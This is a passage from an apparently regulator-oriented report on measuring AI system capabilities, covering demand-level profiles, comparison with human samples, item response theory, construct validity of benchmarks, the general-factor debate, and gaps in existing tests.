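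An official who has only the 18 scores in a system's profile should not expect the accuracy in the table. The predictor that achieved it was trained on thousands of individual results and also used information on how easy each item was to guess. Zhou and colleagues mention that one can predict success by comparing a system's ability scores with an item's demands, but they recommend the trained predictor.

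The predictions were also weakest for reasoning models, the kind that now leads the field. For GPT-4o, which answers without a long chain of intermediate steps, the figure fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on unfamiliar benchmarks. For OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to having too few items that the best models fail. If they are right, the problem has grown, because o1 dates from 2024 and already answered 84% of the battery correctly.

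All 15 models in the preprint are now old, and the newest dates from around the start of 2025. Prunty and colleagues profiled six AI systems in August 2026, but they used their own rubrics and a battery in which no item reaches level 5 and few reach level 4. A regulator that wants an ADeLe profile of a current flagship model will probably have to find harder items and then produce the profile itself. The running costs should be manageable even for a small office, since Zhou and colleagues got nearly the same profiles from a reduced battery of 6,179 items.

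### DeepMind's three stages

Burnell and colleagues propose to test the system, test people on the same tasks, and then locate the system among the people.

Each first-stage task should target a particular ability, and the tasks should vary in format because a quirk of one format can raise or lower scores for reasons unrelated to the ability. Some tasks should be easy for people, because AI systems sometimes fail at those. The evaluators should keep the tasks private so that no developer can train on them, and an independent third party should audit the tasks and the results.

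In the second stage, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions, response format and tools. Burnell and colleagues want the sample to be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education (a high-school degree in the United States). They limit it to this group because real-world situations call for knowledge and skills that people usually develop by adulthood and through schooling.

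In the third stage, the evaluators calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each of the ten faculties. If 1,000 people take the reasoning tasks and the system beats 720 of them, it gets a 72 for reasoning. Sampling error makes that figure uncertain by about three points in either direction, or about six if the sample has only 200 people. Burnell and colleagues also list sources of uncertainty that a bigger sample would not remove, such as poorly written tasks, tasks that measure the wrong ability, and systems that give different answers to the same question on different runs.

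The education requirement changes the result. Suppose a fifth of adults did not finish upper secondary school, and a system outperforms 80% of them and 60% of those who did. Its percentile is then 60 under DeepMind's protocol and 64 among all adults. The gap could be much wider in a worldwide comparison, because schooling varies far more, so a claim that a system is "better than most people" needs to specify which people.

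Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores above the median on all ten faculties as one that can match at least half of the sample. This is true for each faculty separately, but far fewer than half of people score above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would. The actual share is larger because people who do well on one faculty tend to do well on others, but a system that met this standard would still have more even strengths than most people. Missing the standard is therefore not evidence that a system is less able than a typical person.

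### Item response theory instead of averages

To rank people and systems on a faculty, evaluators need one overall score for each of them. Burnell and colleagues note that the simplest way is to average the results of all the tasks in that faculty, and that item response theory could give more robust results. This is a family of statistical models that estimate the difficulty of the items and the ability of the test-takers together. A common version is:

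probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates stronger from weaker test-takers. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. The curve has the same shape as ADeLe's, but item response theory estimates difficulty from who got the item right, while an ADeLe rater judges it from a rubric.

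An invented example shows what this adds. System A gets 73% of its items right, but they are easy, all with difficulty −1. System B gets 50% right on hard items, all with difficulty +1. A has the higher average score, but solving the formula for θ, with a = 1 for every item, gives A an ability of 0 and B an ability of 1. The formula also predicts that A would get only 27% of B's items right. If human ability on this scale follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, A is at the 50th percentile and B at the 84th.

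In DeepMind's protocol, the evaluators would first estimate each item's difficulty from the human sample, then hold those estimates fixed while they estimate the system's ability. Each person would need to answer only part of the battery, as long as the parts overlap, which makes a large battery practical. Items that better distinguish stronger from weaker performers would count for more, whereas a simple average would give a confusing item the same weight as a good one.

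The method assumes that what is hard for people is hard for the machine. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues provide some support for this, citing research in which human measures of difficulty tracked the errors of language models on simple tasks such as addition and anagrams. But a single θ describes a system badly if it solves the hardest items and fails some of the easiest. Evaluators should check how well the predicted pattern of answers matches the real one before they publish a percentile.

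They could estimate the difficulties from AI systems instead, but the results would change with each new group of models, as factor analysis results do. Under any version of the formula, a system that answers every item correctly has no finite ability estimate, because a higher θ always fits its answers a little better.

Most real items also require several abilities at once, but the basic formula handles only one. Prunty and colleagues extend it by subtracting the item's demand for each ability from the system's level to get a margin, then combining the margins into a probability of success. Suppose a system has a level of 4 for reasoning and 2 for planning, and an item demands 3 of each. The margins are +1 and −1. If strong reasoning can make up for weak planning, the margins average zero and the system should succeed 50% of the time. If the weakest ability decides the outcome, the combined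 margin is −1 and the probability drops to 27%. Their model has a setting that moves smoothly between these two assumptions.

Unlike ADeLe's filter, this method uses every item and gives a range for each ability instead of a single number, but it requires more assumptions. Results from only one system cannot show whether a failure came from low ability or from an item that depends unusually heavily on that ability, so Prunty and colleagues give all abilities equal weight. The calculation also starts with a prior estimate of about 3 for each level, and if the battery has few hard items, a strong system's estimate will depend substantially on that starting value. Many demands rose and fell together across items, so the researchers had to merge their 16 scales into eight, which raises the question of whether the abilities are separable.

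### When no one in the sample succeeds

Percentiles become unreliable for difficult items because so few people can do them. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose to define an item's level directly by the share of the world's population that would get it right:

level = −log_B(share who succeed)

B is the base, the factor by which success becomes rarer with each level. With a base of 10, one person in 10 succeeds at level 1, one in 100 at level 2 and one in 1,000 at level 3.

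Under that definition, if evaluators give a level 3 item to 200 people chosen at random, the chance that none of them can solve it is 0.999^200, or about 82%. Most studies of that size would therefore record a human success rate of zero, even though a city of a million people would have about 1,000 who could solve the item. To have a 95% chance of including at least one person who could solve it, the evaluators would need about 3,000 people. At level 5, they would need about 300,000.

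The result depends heavily on this assumption. Under the looser rule of thumb in the original ADeLe study, level 3 means one person in 100, and the chance that a sample of 200 contains no one who succeeds is only 13%. Another definition in the same study works out to roughly one person in 330, which raises that chance to 55%. Anyone who translates a demand level into a statement about people therefore has to say which rule they are using.

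### Extrapolating to the whole population

Since nobody can test hundreds of thousands of people on every item, Romero and colleagues use language models to estimate how the rest of the world would do. They start from tests with known human results, including the PISA and TIMSS school assessments, the open ICAR collection of reasoning tests, and a short reasoning test from the UK Biobank health study. For each item, they give the model the question, the correct answer, a description of the people who took the test, and those people's success rate. The model then predicts the rate for the world population, taking into account age, access to education, language and how much people forget after leaving school.

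They tested this by hiding results they already had. They gave a language model the success rate of a subgroup, such as the younger participants, and asked it to predict the rate for everyone who took the test. On ICAR, the five models they tried were off by three to four percentage points on average. Assuming that the subgroup's rate applied to everyone gave an error of about seven points, so the models' predictions were more accurate than that baseline.

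Results were much worse for TIMSS, which covers mathematics and science in many countries. Errors ranged from 12 to 16 points, and the correlation between predicted and actual success rates was only about 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroups' unadjusted rates correlated at about 0.83 with the full results. If the two correlations are comparable, the language models made the ranking of the items worse. Romero and colleagues also found that errors grew with cultural distance, and they warn that the models have Western biases.

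The real task is harder than either validation test because the model has to extrapolate from schoolchildren or British volunteers to people whom no one has tested. In both tests, the subgroup was always part of the group whose results the model had to predict. The problem is worse for rare abilities. An average error of three percentage points is small for an item that half of people can solve, but it is thirty times the true rate for an item that one person in 1,000 can solve. The error may well shrink when success is rare, but confirming this would require the enormous samples that extrapolation is supposed to replace.

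Romero and colleagues used these estimates to calculate a base for several of the ADeLe scales, and the bases differ widely. The last two columns of the table apply their definition to those bases at level 3. The base 10 row shows the original assumption for comparison.

| Scale | Estimated base | Share of people who succeed at level 3 | Chance that 200 people include none of them |
|---|---|---|---|
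| Knowledge | 5.1 | 1 in 130 | 22% |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 1 in 300 | 51% |
| Original assumption for all scales | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 82% |
| Attention | 17 | 1 in 4,900 | 96% |
| Volume (length of the task) | 32 | 1 in 33,000 | 99% |

The base was around 1 for comprehension and spatial reasoning, which would mean that people find the high levels hardly more difficult than the low ones. For mind modelling, the higher levels appeared easier than the lower ones, probably because there were so few items.

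I would not trust the exact values of these bases, but they make it doubtful that a 4 for attention and a 4 for comprehension are equally impressive by human standards. Most readers would assume they are if a profile printed them side by side. Until someone has calibrated the scales with people, a regulator can use ADeLe scores to compare two systems on the same ability, but shouldn't use them to claim that a system is closer to human level in one ability than in another.

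### Recruiting experts

The other remedy is to find the rare people who can do the hard items, but a representative sample is a poor way to find them. Working chemists make up far less than 1% of adults, so a system at the 99th percentile for chemistry knowledge could still know less than every one of them. An official worried about chemical weapons mainly needs to know how the system compares with chemists.

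Suppose experts are 1% of the population, and evaluators test 200 of them on an item, and 20 succeed. If nobody else can do it, the success rate in the whole population is 10% of 1%, or one in 1,000. The evaluators measured this by testing 200 experts instead of thousands of random adults.

The weak point is the assumption that no non-expert can do the task. Even if the evaluators test 200 non-experts and none succeeds, the true rate among non-experts could still be as high as about 1.5%. The rate for the whole population could then be 1.6%, sixteen times the first estimate. Converting expert results into a population figure therefore brings back much of the uncertainty that recruiting experts was supposed to remove. It seems better to report the experts as a separate group and say who they were.

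Recruiting them is also much easier for knowledge than for other abilities. Evaluators can find chemists through their degrees and employers, but no profession is made up of people with exceptional attention or unusually good judgement of their own confidence. To find such people, evaluators could screen a large group with a short test, but they would then need new items for the real comparison, because some people pass a screening test by luck.

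Experts may not raise the ceiling much, either. Specialists average about 70% on one set of doctoral-level science questions that Romero and colleagues cite, and leading models had already reached 85% to 88%.

### Above the whole sample

A system that beats everyone in the sample gets a percentile of 100, but people outside the sample may still do better. If the sample has 200 people, evaluators can be 95% confident that no more than about 1.5% of the population would outperform the system. With 1,000 people, the limit falls to 0.3%. Burnell and colleagues use the 99th percentile as their highest standard, rather than the best score in the sample, because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. They add that even a system at that level on all ten faculties would need further scrutiny, since no practical sample covers the full range of human ability.

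A percentile of 100 also can't show how far above people a system is. Two systems can both score 100 even if one is far more capable, and if this year's model scores 100, next year's will get the same score however much it has improved. The percentile can still reveal a decline, such as when an update takes a system from 100 to 85, and a profile can still show which faculties have yet to reach the human range.

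To measure anything above that range, evaluators have to go back to demand levels. They can score answers to an item that no one in the sample solved, provided they know the correct answer, so ADeLe's curve can continue for as long as someone can write harder items and rate them consistently. But the levels stop corresponding to human success rates sooner. With a base of 10, level 10 would mean that one person in ten billion succeeds, and fewer than ten billion people are alive.

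## Checking that scores measure the abilities they name

A well-fitted curve can still give a precise estimate of the wrong ability. Psychologists call the match between a test and its label construct validity, and they have worked on ways to check it since the 1950s. Regulators can borrow four of their checks and ask for:

- a definition of the ability that is precise enough to rule some items out
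- evidence that different tests of the ability agree with one another
- evidence that those tests agree less with tests of other abilities
- evidence that the score predicts something outside the test.

Test designers rarely supply all of this. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. The team used keywords and a language model to narrow down 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, and 29 experts selected and coded the final set. Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and only 16% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are rough because experts who coded the same papers agreed only moderately (about 0.52 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also stops at 2024 and excludes benchmarks that companies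 released without peer review.

### Defining the ability

"Mathematical ability" can mean different things to different people. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) contrast a software engineer, who wants to know whether a model will be accurate in a particular product, with a cognitive scientist, who wants to compare it with human thinking. They recommend a procedure from Wallach and colleagues, in which test designers write down one definition for one purpose before they write any test items. Showing that an item is bad requires a written definition to check it against.

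In Bean and colleagues' review, 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were of contested concepts. Of the benchmarks, 61% measured an ability made up of several smaller ones, which the reviewers recommend measuring separately.

Bean and colleagues examine GSM8K, a well-known set of grade-school mathematics problems. Its creators say the problems need only basic arithmetic and are difficult because they combine reading comprehension with logical reasoning. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics, but they want clearer arguments from anyone who uses the results to make claims about logical reasoning in general. They suggest rating how much of each skill every problem demands, as the ADeLe method does. They also note that models have done significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably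 because the originals had leaked into training data. A regulator could therefore accept a high GSM8K score as evidence that a model solves school word problems, but not as a measure of reasoning.

This check takes the least work of the four. An official can ask for the definition, a list of what it excludes, and fifty items chosen at random, then see whether each item fits the definition.

### Agreement within and between abilities

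The next two checks need results from many systems. Suppose evaluators give two reasoning tests and two planning tests to the same group of systems. If the labels are right, tests of the same ability should rank the systems in much the same order, and tests of different abilities should agree less. Correlations of 0.8 within each ability and 0.5 between them would support two separate rows in a profile. If all the correlations were 0.8, separating reasoning from planning would add no information. If they were all 0.2, the tests would probably be too noisy, or the concepts too loose, to support any row.

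The psychologists Campbell and Fiske, who set out this approach in 1959, warned that two tests may agree only because they share a format, such as multiple choice. Evaluators should therefore measure each ability in several formats and check that the format does not explain the agreement.

A developer has too few models of its own to do this. If evaluators measure a correlation of 0.5 across ten systems, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.86. With 53 systems, the range narrows to about 0.27 to 0.68, though it is wider if many of the systems are closely related. It makes more sense for the test battery's designer to supply this evidence once and renew it as the models change.

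### What happened when researchers checked 56 benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied these two checks to 56 benchmarks and 53 models from 31 model families. Seventeen of the benchmarks are meant to measure a capability, and the other 39 are meant to measure some aspect of safety. The researchers gave each benchmark one of eleven labels based on its creators' description. Four labels were capabilities (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation), and the other seven included bias, privacy and refusal of harmful requests.

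The researchers dropped eight benchmarks before the main analysis. On four of them, the best model barely beat the median model. On the other four, scores depended on whether models followed the answer format. The instructions for one of these, bAbI, call for a one-word reply, but the correct answer to 52 of its 1,000 items is a two-step route, such as "west north". Forty-seven of the models got all 52 wrong. The researchers kept 48 benchmarks, 37 of which had right-or-wrong marks for individual items.

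On average, model rankings on two capability benchmarks with the same label were no more similar than rankings on two with different labels. The difference in correlation was zero to two decimal places, excluding summarisation, which was distinct from the other capabilities. A model's rank on a reasoning test therefore predicted its rank on a knowledge test about as well as it predicted its rank on another reasoning test.

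Desai and colleagues then looked at individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted one statistical model in which every AI model has a single ability for both benchmarks, and another in which it has a separate ability for each. They hid a fifth of the answers and compared how well the two statistical models predicted them. The table shows how much the AUROC rose when abilities were separate.

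| Pair of benchmarks | Gain from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Two knowledge tests | 0.002 |
| A reasoning test and a knowledge test | 0.011 |
| Two reasoning tests | 0.016 |
| Two refusal tests | 0.021 |
| A refusal test and an over-refusal test | 0.062 |

Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so the two kinds of test rank models in roughly opposite orders. The large gain in the last row shows that the method can detect a real difference between two concepts. It detected hardly any difference between reasoning and knowledge, which were slightly easier to treat as one ability than two reasoning tests were.

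The scoring format also mattered. Desai and colleagues examined what predicted the correlation between any two of the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. Sharing a format had a coefficient of 0.275, compared with 0.138 for sharing a concept. When they classified formats only by whether a language model marks the test, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of a shared concept disappeared.

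That result is weaker than it looks because language models grade nearly all of the study's refusal tests and none of its reasoning tests. Tests that differ in format therefore usually also differ in whether they measure refusal or reasoning. The best evidence that format itself matters comes from one multiple-choice refusal test, whose rankings resembled those of other multiple-choice tests more than those of other refusal tests. A regulator should still insist on at least two formats for each ability, since this adds little burden.

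The researchers mention several limits of their own:

- **The general factor:** Their comparison between labels does not allow for a single general ability that may raise or lower a model's performance on almost everything. They suggest that future work should subtract it first and see whether the remaining differences follow the labels.
- **Vague concepts:** If two benchmarks disagree, one may be bad, or their creators may have meant different things by the same word.
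- **Composite measures:** The item-level analysis assumes that each benchmark measures roughly one thing. Some good measures don't. The Apgar score for newborns combines five signs that need not go together.

The general factor is the most important of these. If it dominates, reasoning and knowledge tests will correlate strongly even if each also measures something distinct, and a small difference could easily go undetected. But the measured difference was about zero. A real difference could produce that result only if tests with the same label depended less on the general factor than tests with different labels do, which is possible but has not been shown.

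The study also used only tasks with a single question and a single answer, so it provides no evidence about planning over a long project or remembering something from last week. Within that scope, the result seems robust, since almost all of the main findings held separately for older and newer models.

### Safety tests that partly measure capability

Officials will often read a capability profile alongside results from safety tests, some of which may also measure ability. The clearest case in Desai and colleagues' study is BBQ, a widely used test of social bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to know. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that just reasons badly.

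Accuracy on the bias benchmark BBQ correlated more strongly with the reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% range 0.07 to 0.23). Developers rely on BBQ, which Desai and colleagues list as the only bias benchmark in the releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. If a company cites higher BBQ accuracy as evidence that bias has fallen, the model may only have become better at noticing when a question has no answer.

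More knowledge can also make a model look more biased. Another bias test prompts a model with someone's age, education, sex and race to predict whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year, and measures how much the answers differ between groups. A model that knows more about real inequality may give answers that differ more. The test's results correlated negatively with results on knowledge tests, and this correlation was stronger than the one with other bias tests.

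Desai and colleagues found a similar pattern for ethics, privacy and unsafe behaviour, and they cite an earlier study by Ren and colleagues that found strong correlations between many safety benchmarks and general capability. But in their own data, across these three concepts and bias, safety tests' correlations with capability tests were on average only 0.04 higher than their correlations with tests of other safety concepts. Checking each safety test is better than assuming they all measure capability.

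The opposite mistake is to read a propensity as an ability. One benchmark in the study, WMDP, uses multiple-choice questions to test for knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer 666 of the 1,000 questions, and the study counts refusals as wrong answers. A model that knew 80% of the answers but refused 666 questions would get about 267 right, or 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. An official who saw only the score would conclude that the model knew almost nothing dangerous. Regulators should ask for the number of refusals alongside every ability score.

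### Whether ten scores carry more information than one

The main objection to capability profiles is that one general factor may account for most results. If systems that do well on one test also do well on nearly all the others, a chart of ten abilities could give regulators little more information than a single score.

A lot of evidence supports such a factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models' results on ten popular benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) looked only at frontier models, where the gap between small and large models would not inflate the factor, and found that the first component still accounted for 79% of the variance.

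Other results suggest that some abilities do vary separately. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) also found a single factor, in 19 models and five benchmarks, but the correlation between a coding test and a hard test of general knowledge was only 0.04. The paper includes correlations from as few as five models, so this one may be due to chance. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) compared academic subjects and found that most stayed close to a general trait, while mathematics and physics departed from it most clearly. If a regulator's profile can have only two rows, it may be better to separate quantitative ability from everything else than to separate reasoning from knowledge.

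Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor is mostly a stand-in for model size. He collected the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks, ranging from tracking shuffled objects to recognising sarcasm. An ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the tasks' common variance, and models with more parameters tended to score higher on it. Kearns then built what he calls a structured capabilities model, in which size influences several abilities and the abilities influence the scores along an S-shaped curve. This model had no dominant factor. Its three main factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance, and corresponded roughly to simple counting and parsing, common sense and reasoning, and keeping track of several steps.

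His own comparisons cast some doubt on the explanation. When he used the S-shaped curve but left size out, he got almost the same three factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%. So the curve, rather than the information about size, seems to have split up the dominant factor. When he removed the effect of size from each task, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explains some of the correlation, but models of the same size still tend to be good or bad at many tasks together. The thesis shows that the apparent strength of a general factor depends on the statistical assumptions, so a regulator should be wary of any single percentage.

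The origin of the general factor matters less to an official than how much variation it leaves unexplained. Suppose that ability scores vary between models with a standard deviation of one level, and that one factor explains 75% of the variance in each ability. The unexplained part then has a standard deviation of √0.25, or half a level. On any one ability, about one model in 20 would be at least a full level above or below what its general score predicts. With ten abilities and independent deviations, 37% of models would be that far off on at least one. Some of these gaps would be measurement error, so the true figure would be lower, but the general score could still miss differences that a regulator would want to know about.

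Correlations also ignore a system's strengths and weaknesses when every system shares them. In this invented example, one factor explains everything:

| System | Reasoning | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| C | 2 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 2 |
| E | 4 | 3 |

The correlation is perfect, so anyone who knows a system's reasoning score can work out its planning score. But all three systems plan a full level worse than they reason, which matters to anyone deciding whether to let them run a project unattended. In a real example, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing new memories under the ten-part AGI definition. A general index would be enough in such a case only if someone had first measured each ability and worked out how it relates to the index, and then repeated the work whenever a new kind of model changed the pattern.

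### Separating abilities item by item

Zhou and colleagues answer the objection by rating what each item demands instead of trusting the benchmark's label. They found that many benchmarks lack specificity, which means their items also demand abilities the benchmark does not claim to measure. Many also lack sensitivity, because they have too few items at some levels of the ability they do claim to measure. If most questions in a "reasoning" benchmark require specialist knowledge, its scores will correlate with scores on knowledge tests even if the two abilities are separate. That would be a fault in the questions, which evaluators could fix by comparing items that demand much reasoning and little knowledge with items that demand the reverse.

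This is a good reply to Desai and colleagues' findings about whole benchmarks, but it does not yet answer the objection about the general factor. Zhou and colleagues point to the moderate correlations between most of their scales as a sign that the abilities may be distinct. But those correlations are between the demands of questions, and a question can demand knowledge without reasoning even if every system that gains one also gains the other.

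Evidence that the abilities are separate has to come from testing the AI systems themselves. In the same study, size and training affected knowledge and reasoning scores differently, which is some evidence of separate abilities, but the study covers only 15 models. Test items can also make abilities hard to separate. Prunty and colleagues, for example, had to merge scales because the items' demands overlapped.

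The reply needs a direct test, which could practically be done in two ways. The simpler one is to repeat Desai and colleagues' item-level comparison with new labels. Researchers would pool all the items, sort them by the ability each demands most, and check whether separate abilities now predict hidden answers better than a single ability does. A gain of about 0.01, as between reasoning and knowledge tests, would suggest that the ratings had not separated anything new. A gain closer to the 0.06 for refusal and over-refusal would be strong evidence for giving the abilities separate rows. Desai and colleagues have released their item-level data, so this would not require running the models again.

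The more demanding way is to test whether the profile predicts results on new items better than the average does. Take Systems A and B from the start of this report, which both average 2.5. A scores 4.1 for reasoning and 1.2 for judging its own confidence, and B scores 2.5 for each. The average predicts that they will do equally well on every item, while the profile predicts that A will beat B on an item that demands level 4 reasoning and little else, and that B will beat A on an item that requires a system to judge its own confidence at level 2. If the profile is right much more often than the average on items like these, it carries information that the average does not.

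A fair comparison should give the single index a difficulty rating for every item as well as an overall score for every system. The evaluators should also publish both sets of predictions before they run the systems, and include plenty of items that draw heavily on some abilities and little on others. The two methods will mostly agree on items that demand a little of every ability, so those items will provide little evidence about which method predicts better.

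The published results do not settle whether a profile predicts scores better than a general index. Zhou and colleagues showed that demand ratings predicted better than question text when the material was unfamiliar, but a predictor based on text is not a general index. Kearns came somewhat closer. He left out one of the 19 tasks at a time, estimated each model's abilities from the other 18, and used them to predict the scores of the best fifth of models on the missing task. His method had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a rival method based on principal components and 3.56 for model size alone. It was more accurate on 12 of the 19 tasks. But its advantage over the rival method was not statistically significant, and about 70% of the improvement came from a single task. Neither alternative was the general index needed for the comparison, because the rival method also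 used several components and model size is a poor substitute for a general ability score.

Until someone runs such a contest, the most reasonable position is that separate rows based on item ratings are plausible but unproven, and that ordinary benchmarks do not justify separate rows for reasoning and knowledge.

### Tests that psychologists validated on people

Using a test that psychologists have already validated does not necessarily avoid these problems, because their evidence shows what the test measures in people. Kearns argues that human theories and tools do not transfer directly to language models, since the models learn differently from people. Training data may contain the test, and performance depends predictably on a model's size.

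In a common test of whether children understand false beliefs, Sally puts a marble in a basket, and someone moves it while she is away. If a four-year-old correctly answers that Sally will look in the basket, a psychologist can reasonably infer that the child understands false beliefs, because the child has not read about the puzzle. A language model has probably been trained on text about it, so its correct answer could come from either understanding or memory. To distinguish the two, evaluators need to change the story enough that memory would give the wrong answer.

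Human exams also leave out questions that nobody would think of asking a person. Bean and colleagues point out that an exam rarely repeats a question in different words, because examiners assume that someone who understood it once will understand it again. Language models, however, can be sensitive to small changes in wording. The reviewers also cite AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators and uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score therefore does not show that a model can handle awkward numbers. The exam is valid for people partly because almost anyone who can solve its problems could also do the longer sums.

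This matters for DeepMind's protocol, which ranks a system among people who do the same tasks. A system could outscore 72% of the sample on the reasoning tasks without being better at *reasoning* than those people, if it reached its answers in a way that would fail on slightly different tasks. Private, newly written items make it less likely that the system has memorised the answers, but testers still need to vary the wording and format.

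Human tests are still useful because they come with clear definitions and decades of work on how to isolate one ability from another, which few AI benchmarks have. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* draws on this work and argues for tests of distinct, basic cognitive tasks because popular benchmarks overlap so much.

If such a test correlates only weakly with the popular benchmarks, it may be measuring a separate ability, or it may just be noisy. Evaluators can find out by giving the systems a second version with new items. Suppose the test correlates at 0.4 with the benchmarks. If the two versions correlate at 0.9, the test is measuring something consistently, and most of it is separate from what the benchmarks measure. If they correlate at only 0.45, the test is mostly noise. A regulator should ask for the correlation between versions whenever a developer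 claims to have measured something new.

### Predicting something outside the test

The last check is whether the score predicts an outcome that matters to the official's decision. A score can pass all the earlier checks and still be of no use to the official. For example, scores on reasoning tests could correlate more closely with one another than with scores on planning tests because the reasoning tests share a type of puzzle that nobody meets outside a laboratory.

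This evidence is scarce. In Bean and colleagues' review, fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 31% of the papers compared their results with a more realistic setting. The other checks cannot replace it. *One Capability or Many?* found that tests based on the structure of the scores and tests based on prediction gave conflicting results on the validity of economic benchmarks for frontier models.

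To check a planning score, evaluators might use the share of week-long software projects that a system completes without help. They would predict that share from the system's average score alone, then from the average plus the planning score, and compare the two predictions. If the second is no better, the profile may still be accurate, but the official could have made the same decision without the planning score.

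Evaluators need to name the outcome before they see the scores. With ten abilities and five possible outcomes, there are 50 correlations, and about two or three would be significant at the usual 5% level by chance even if none were real. A developer who could choose which correlations to report could present those as evidence that the scores are valid.

Regulators will rarely get all this evidence for every row, and what they can do with an incomplete row depends on what is missing. If the ability has no clear definition, they should disregard the score. If the evidence doesn't show that two rows measure different abilities, they can merge the rows and lose little. If nobody has shown that a score predicts anything outside the test, an official can still use it to choose what to investigate next, but should not decide a case on that score alone.

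## Finding what the tests leave out

The validity checks in the previous section only work for abilities that someone has tested. To find the others, a regulator can draw a grid with a row for each ability that the decision depends on and a column for each available test, and give every cell one of three marks:

- **Well tested:** the test measures the ability over a useful range of difficulty, its scored items are private or newly generated, and there is evidence that it is valid.
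- **Publicly exposed:** the test measures the ability, but developers could have trained on some or all of the items.
- **Empty:** the test doesn't measure the ability, or measures too little of it to support a score.

Regulators have to choose which abilities to list as rows in a profile based on the decision they are making. If they start from the available tests, they will leave out any ability that none of those tests measures.

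### The gaps in DeepMind's list

Burnell and colleagues consider existing benchmarks useful for measuring problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but see large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good benchmarks are also fully public. The researchers conclude that existing tests cannot reliably measure a system's cognitive abilities.

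In March 2026, DeepMind opened a competition on Kaggle, a platform for data science contests, asking for tests of those four neglected abilities and of executive functions. According to Burnell and colleagues, it offered $200,000, divided into ten track prizes and four grand prizes.

Turn Bench was one of the winners, in the executive functions track. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, a blog post by one of its two designers, describes eight simple turn-based games. In the four farm games, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. The goal changes midway, so a good player may have to abandon a half-built farm. In the four battle games, the player has to work out which creatures beat which, and adapt if the match-ups or the opponent's behaviour change.

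Turn Bench therefore mostly measures whether a model notices that its plan has stopped working and switches to a better one. In one run, a Claude Haiku model wrote that building the farm had been a critical mistake, then kept building it. To save computing costs, the software awards a win in the farm games as soon as the model switches correctly, so the score does not show whether the model would have carried out the new plan. The five people who tried the games found them easy, but five is far too few to calculate the percentiles in DeepMind's protocol. The designer also concedes that the games do not closely match real work and that it is not known whether the results hold under different prompts.

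The same post describes a betting game for metacognition. The model can answer a question or abstain, and its choices under different scoring rules reveal how confident it is. For example, if a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and abstaining earns nothing, answering raises the expected score only if p − 3(1 − p) > 0, where p is the chance of being right. To maximize its expected score, the model should therefore answer only when it is more than 75% confident. The game tests whether the model acts on its confidence, which it may not do even if it can state a percentage. The test assumes that the model tries to maximize its score and is indifferent to risk.

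Two other projects from the competition cover different parts of the gap, though neither is known to have won. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes a planning test in which models draw up staff rotas and software calculates the best possible answer for comparison. The software can generate new rotas at any time, which makes memorised answers much less useful. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) has 452 items in five main tasks, one for each ability in the competition, and every item includes extra questions about how well the model monitors its own performance. Its items for executive functions test flexibility, task switching and the suppression of habitual responses, but not planning, so an official who assumed they covered planning would wrongly mark the planning cell as full.

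A small version of the grid might look like this. "Empty" in the second column means large gaps, since a few tests do exist.

| Ability | Established benchmarks | Turn Bench | Monitoring Battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem solving | Publicly exposed | Empty | Empty |
| Perception | Publicly exposed | Empty | Empty |
| World knowledge | Publicly exposed | Empty | Empty |
| Executive functions | Empty | Publicly exposed | Publicly exposed |
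| Attention | Empty | Empty | Publicly exposed |
| Learning | Empty | Empty | Publicly exposed |
| Metacognition | Empty | Empty | Publicly exposed |
| Social cognition | Empty | Empty | Publicly exposed |

No cell qualifies as well tested. Turn Bench counts as exposed because anyone can play its games online, and the Monitoring Battery is exposed because its designers have published sample items.

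Other tests could improve some of the rows. According to ARC Prize (2026), ARC-AGI-3 puts a system in unfamiliar environments, similar to video games, where it has to explore, learn the rules and plan, and some of the games are secret. That solves most of the exposure problem, but a single combined score for exploring, learning and planning cannot fill separate rows. For social cognition, Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) describes models playing Werewolf, a party game in which players have to work out who is lying. A good player notices when someone's votes contradict their claims, which is a useful skill to test but only a small part of social cognition.

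### Auditing against the EU's Code of Practice

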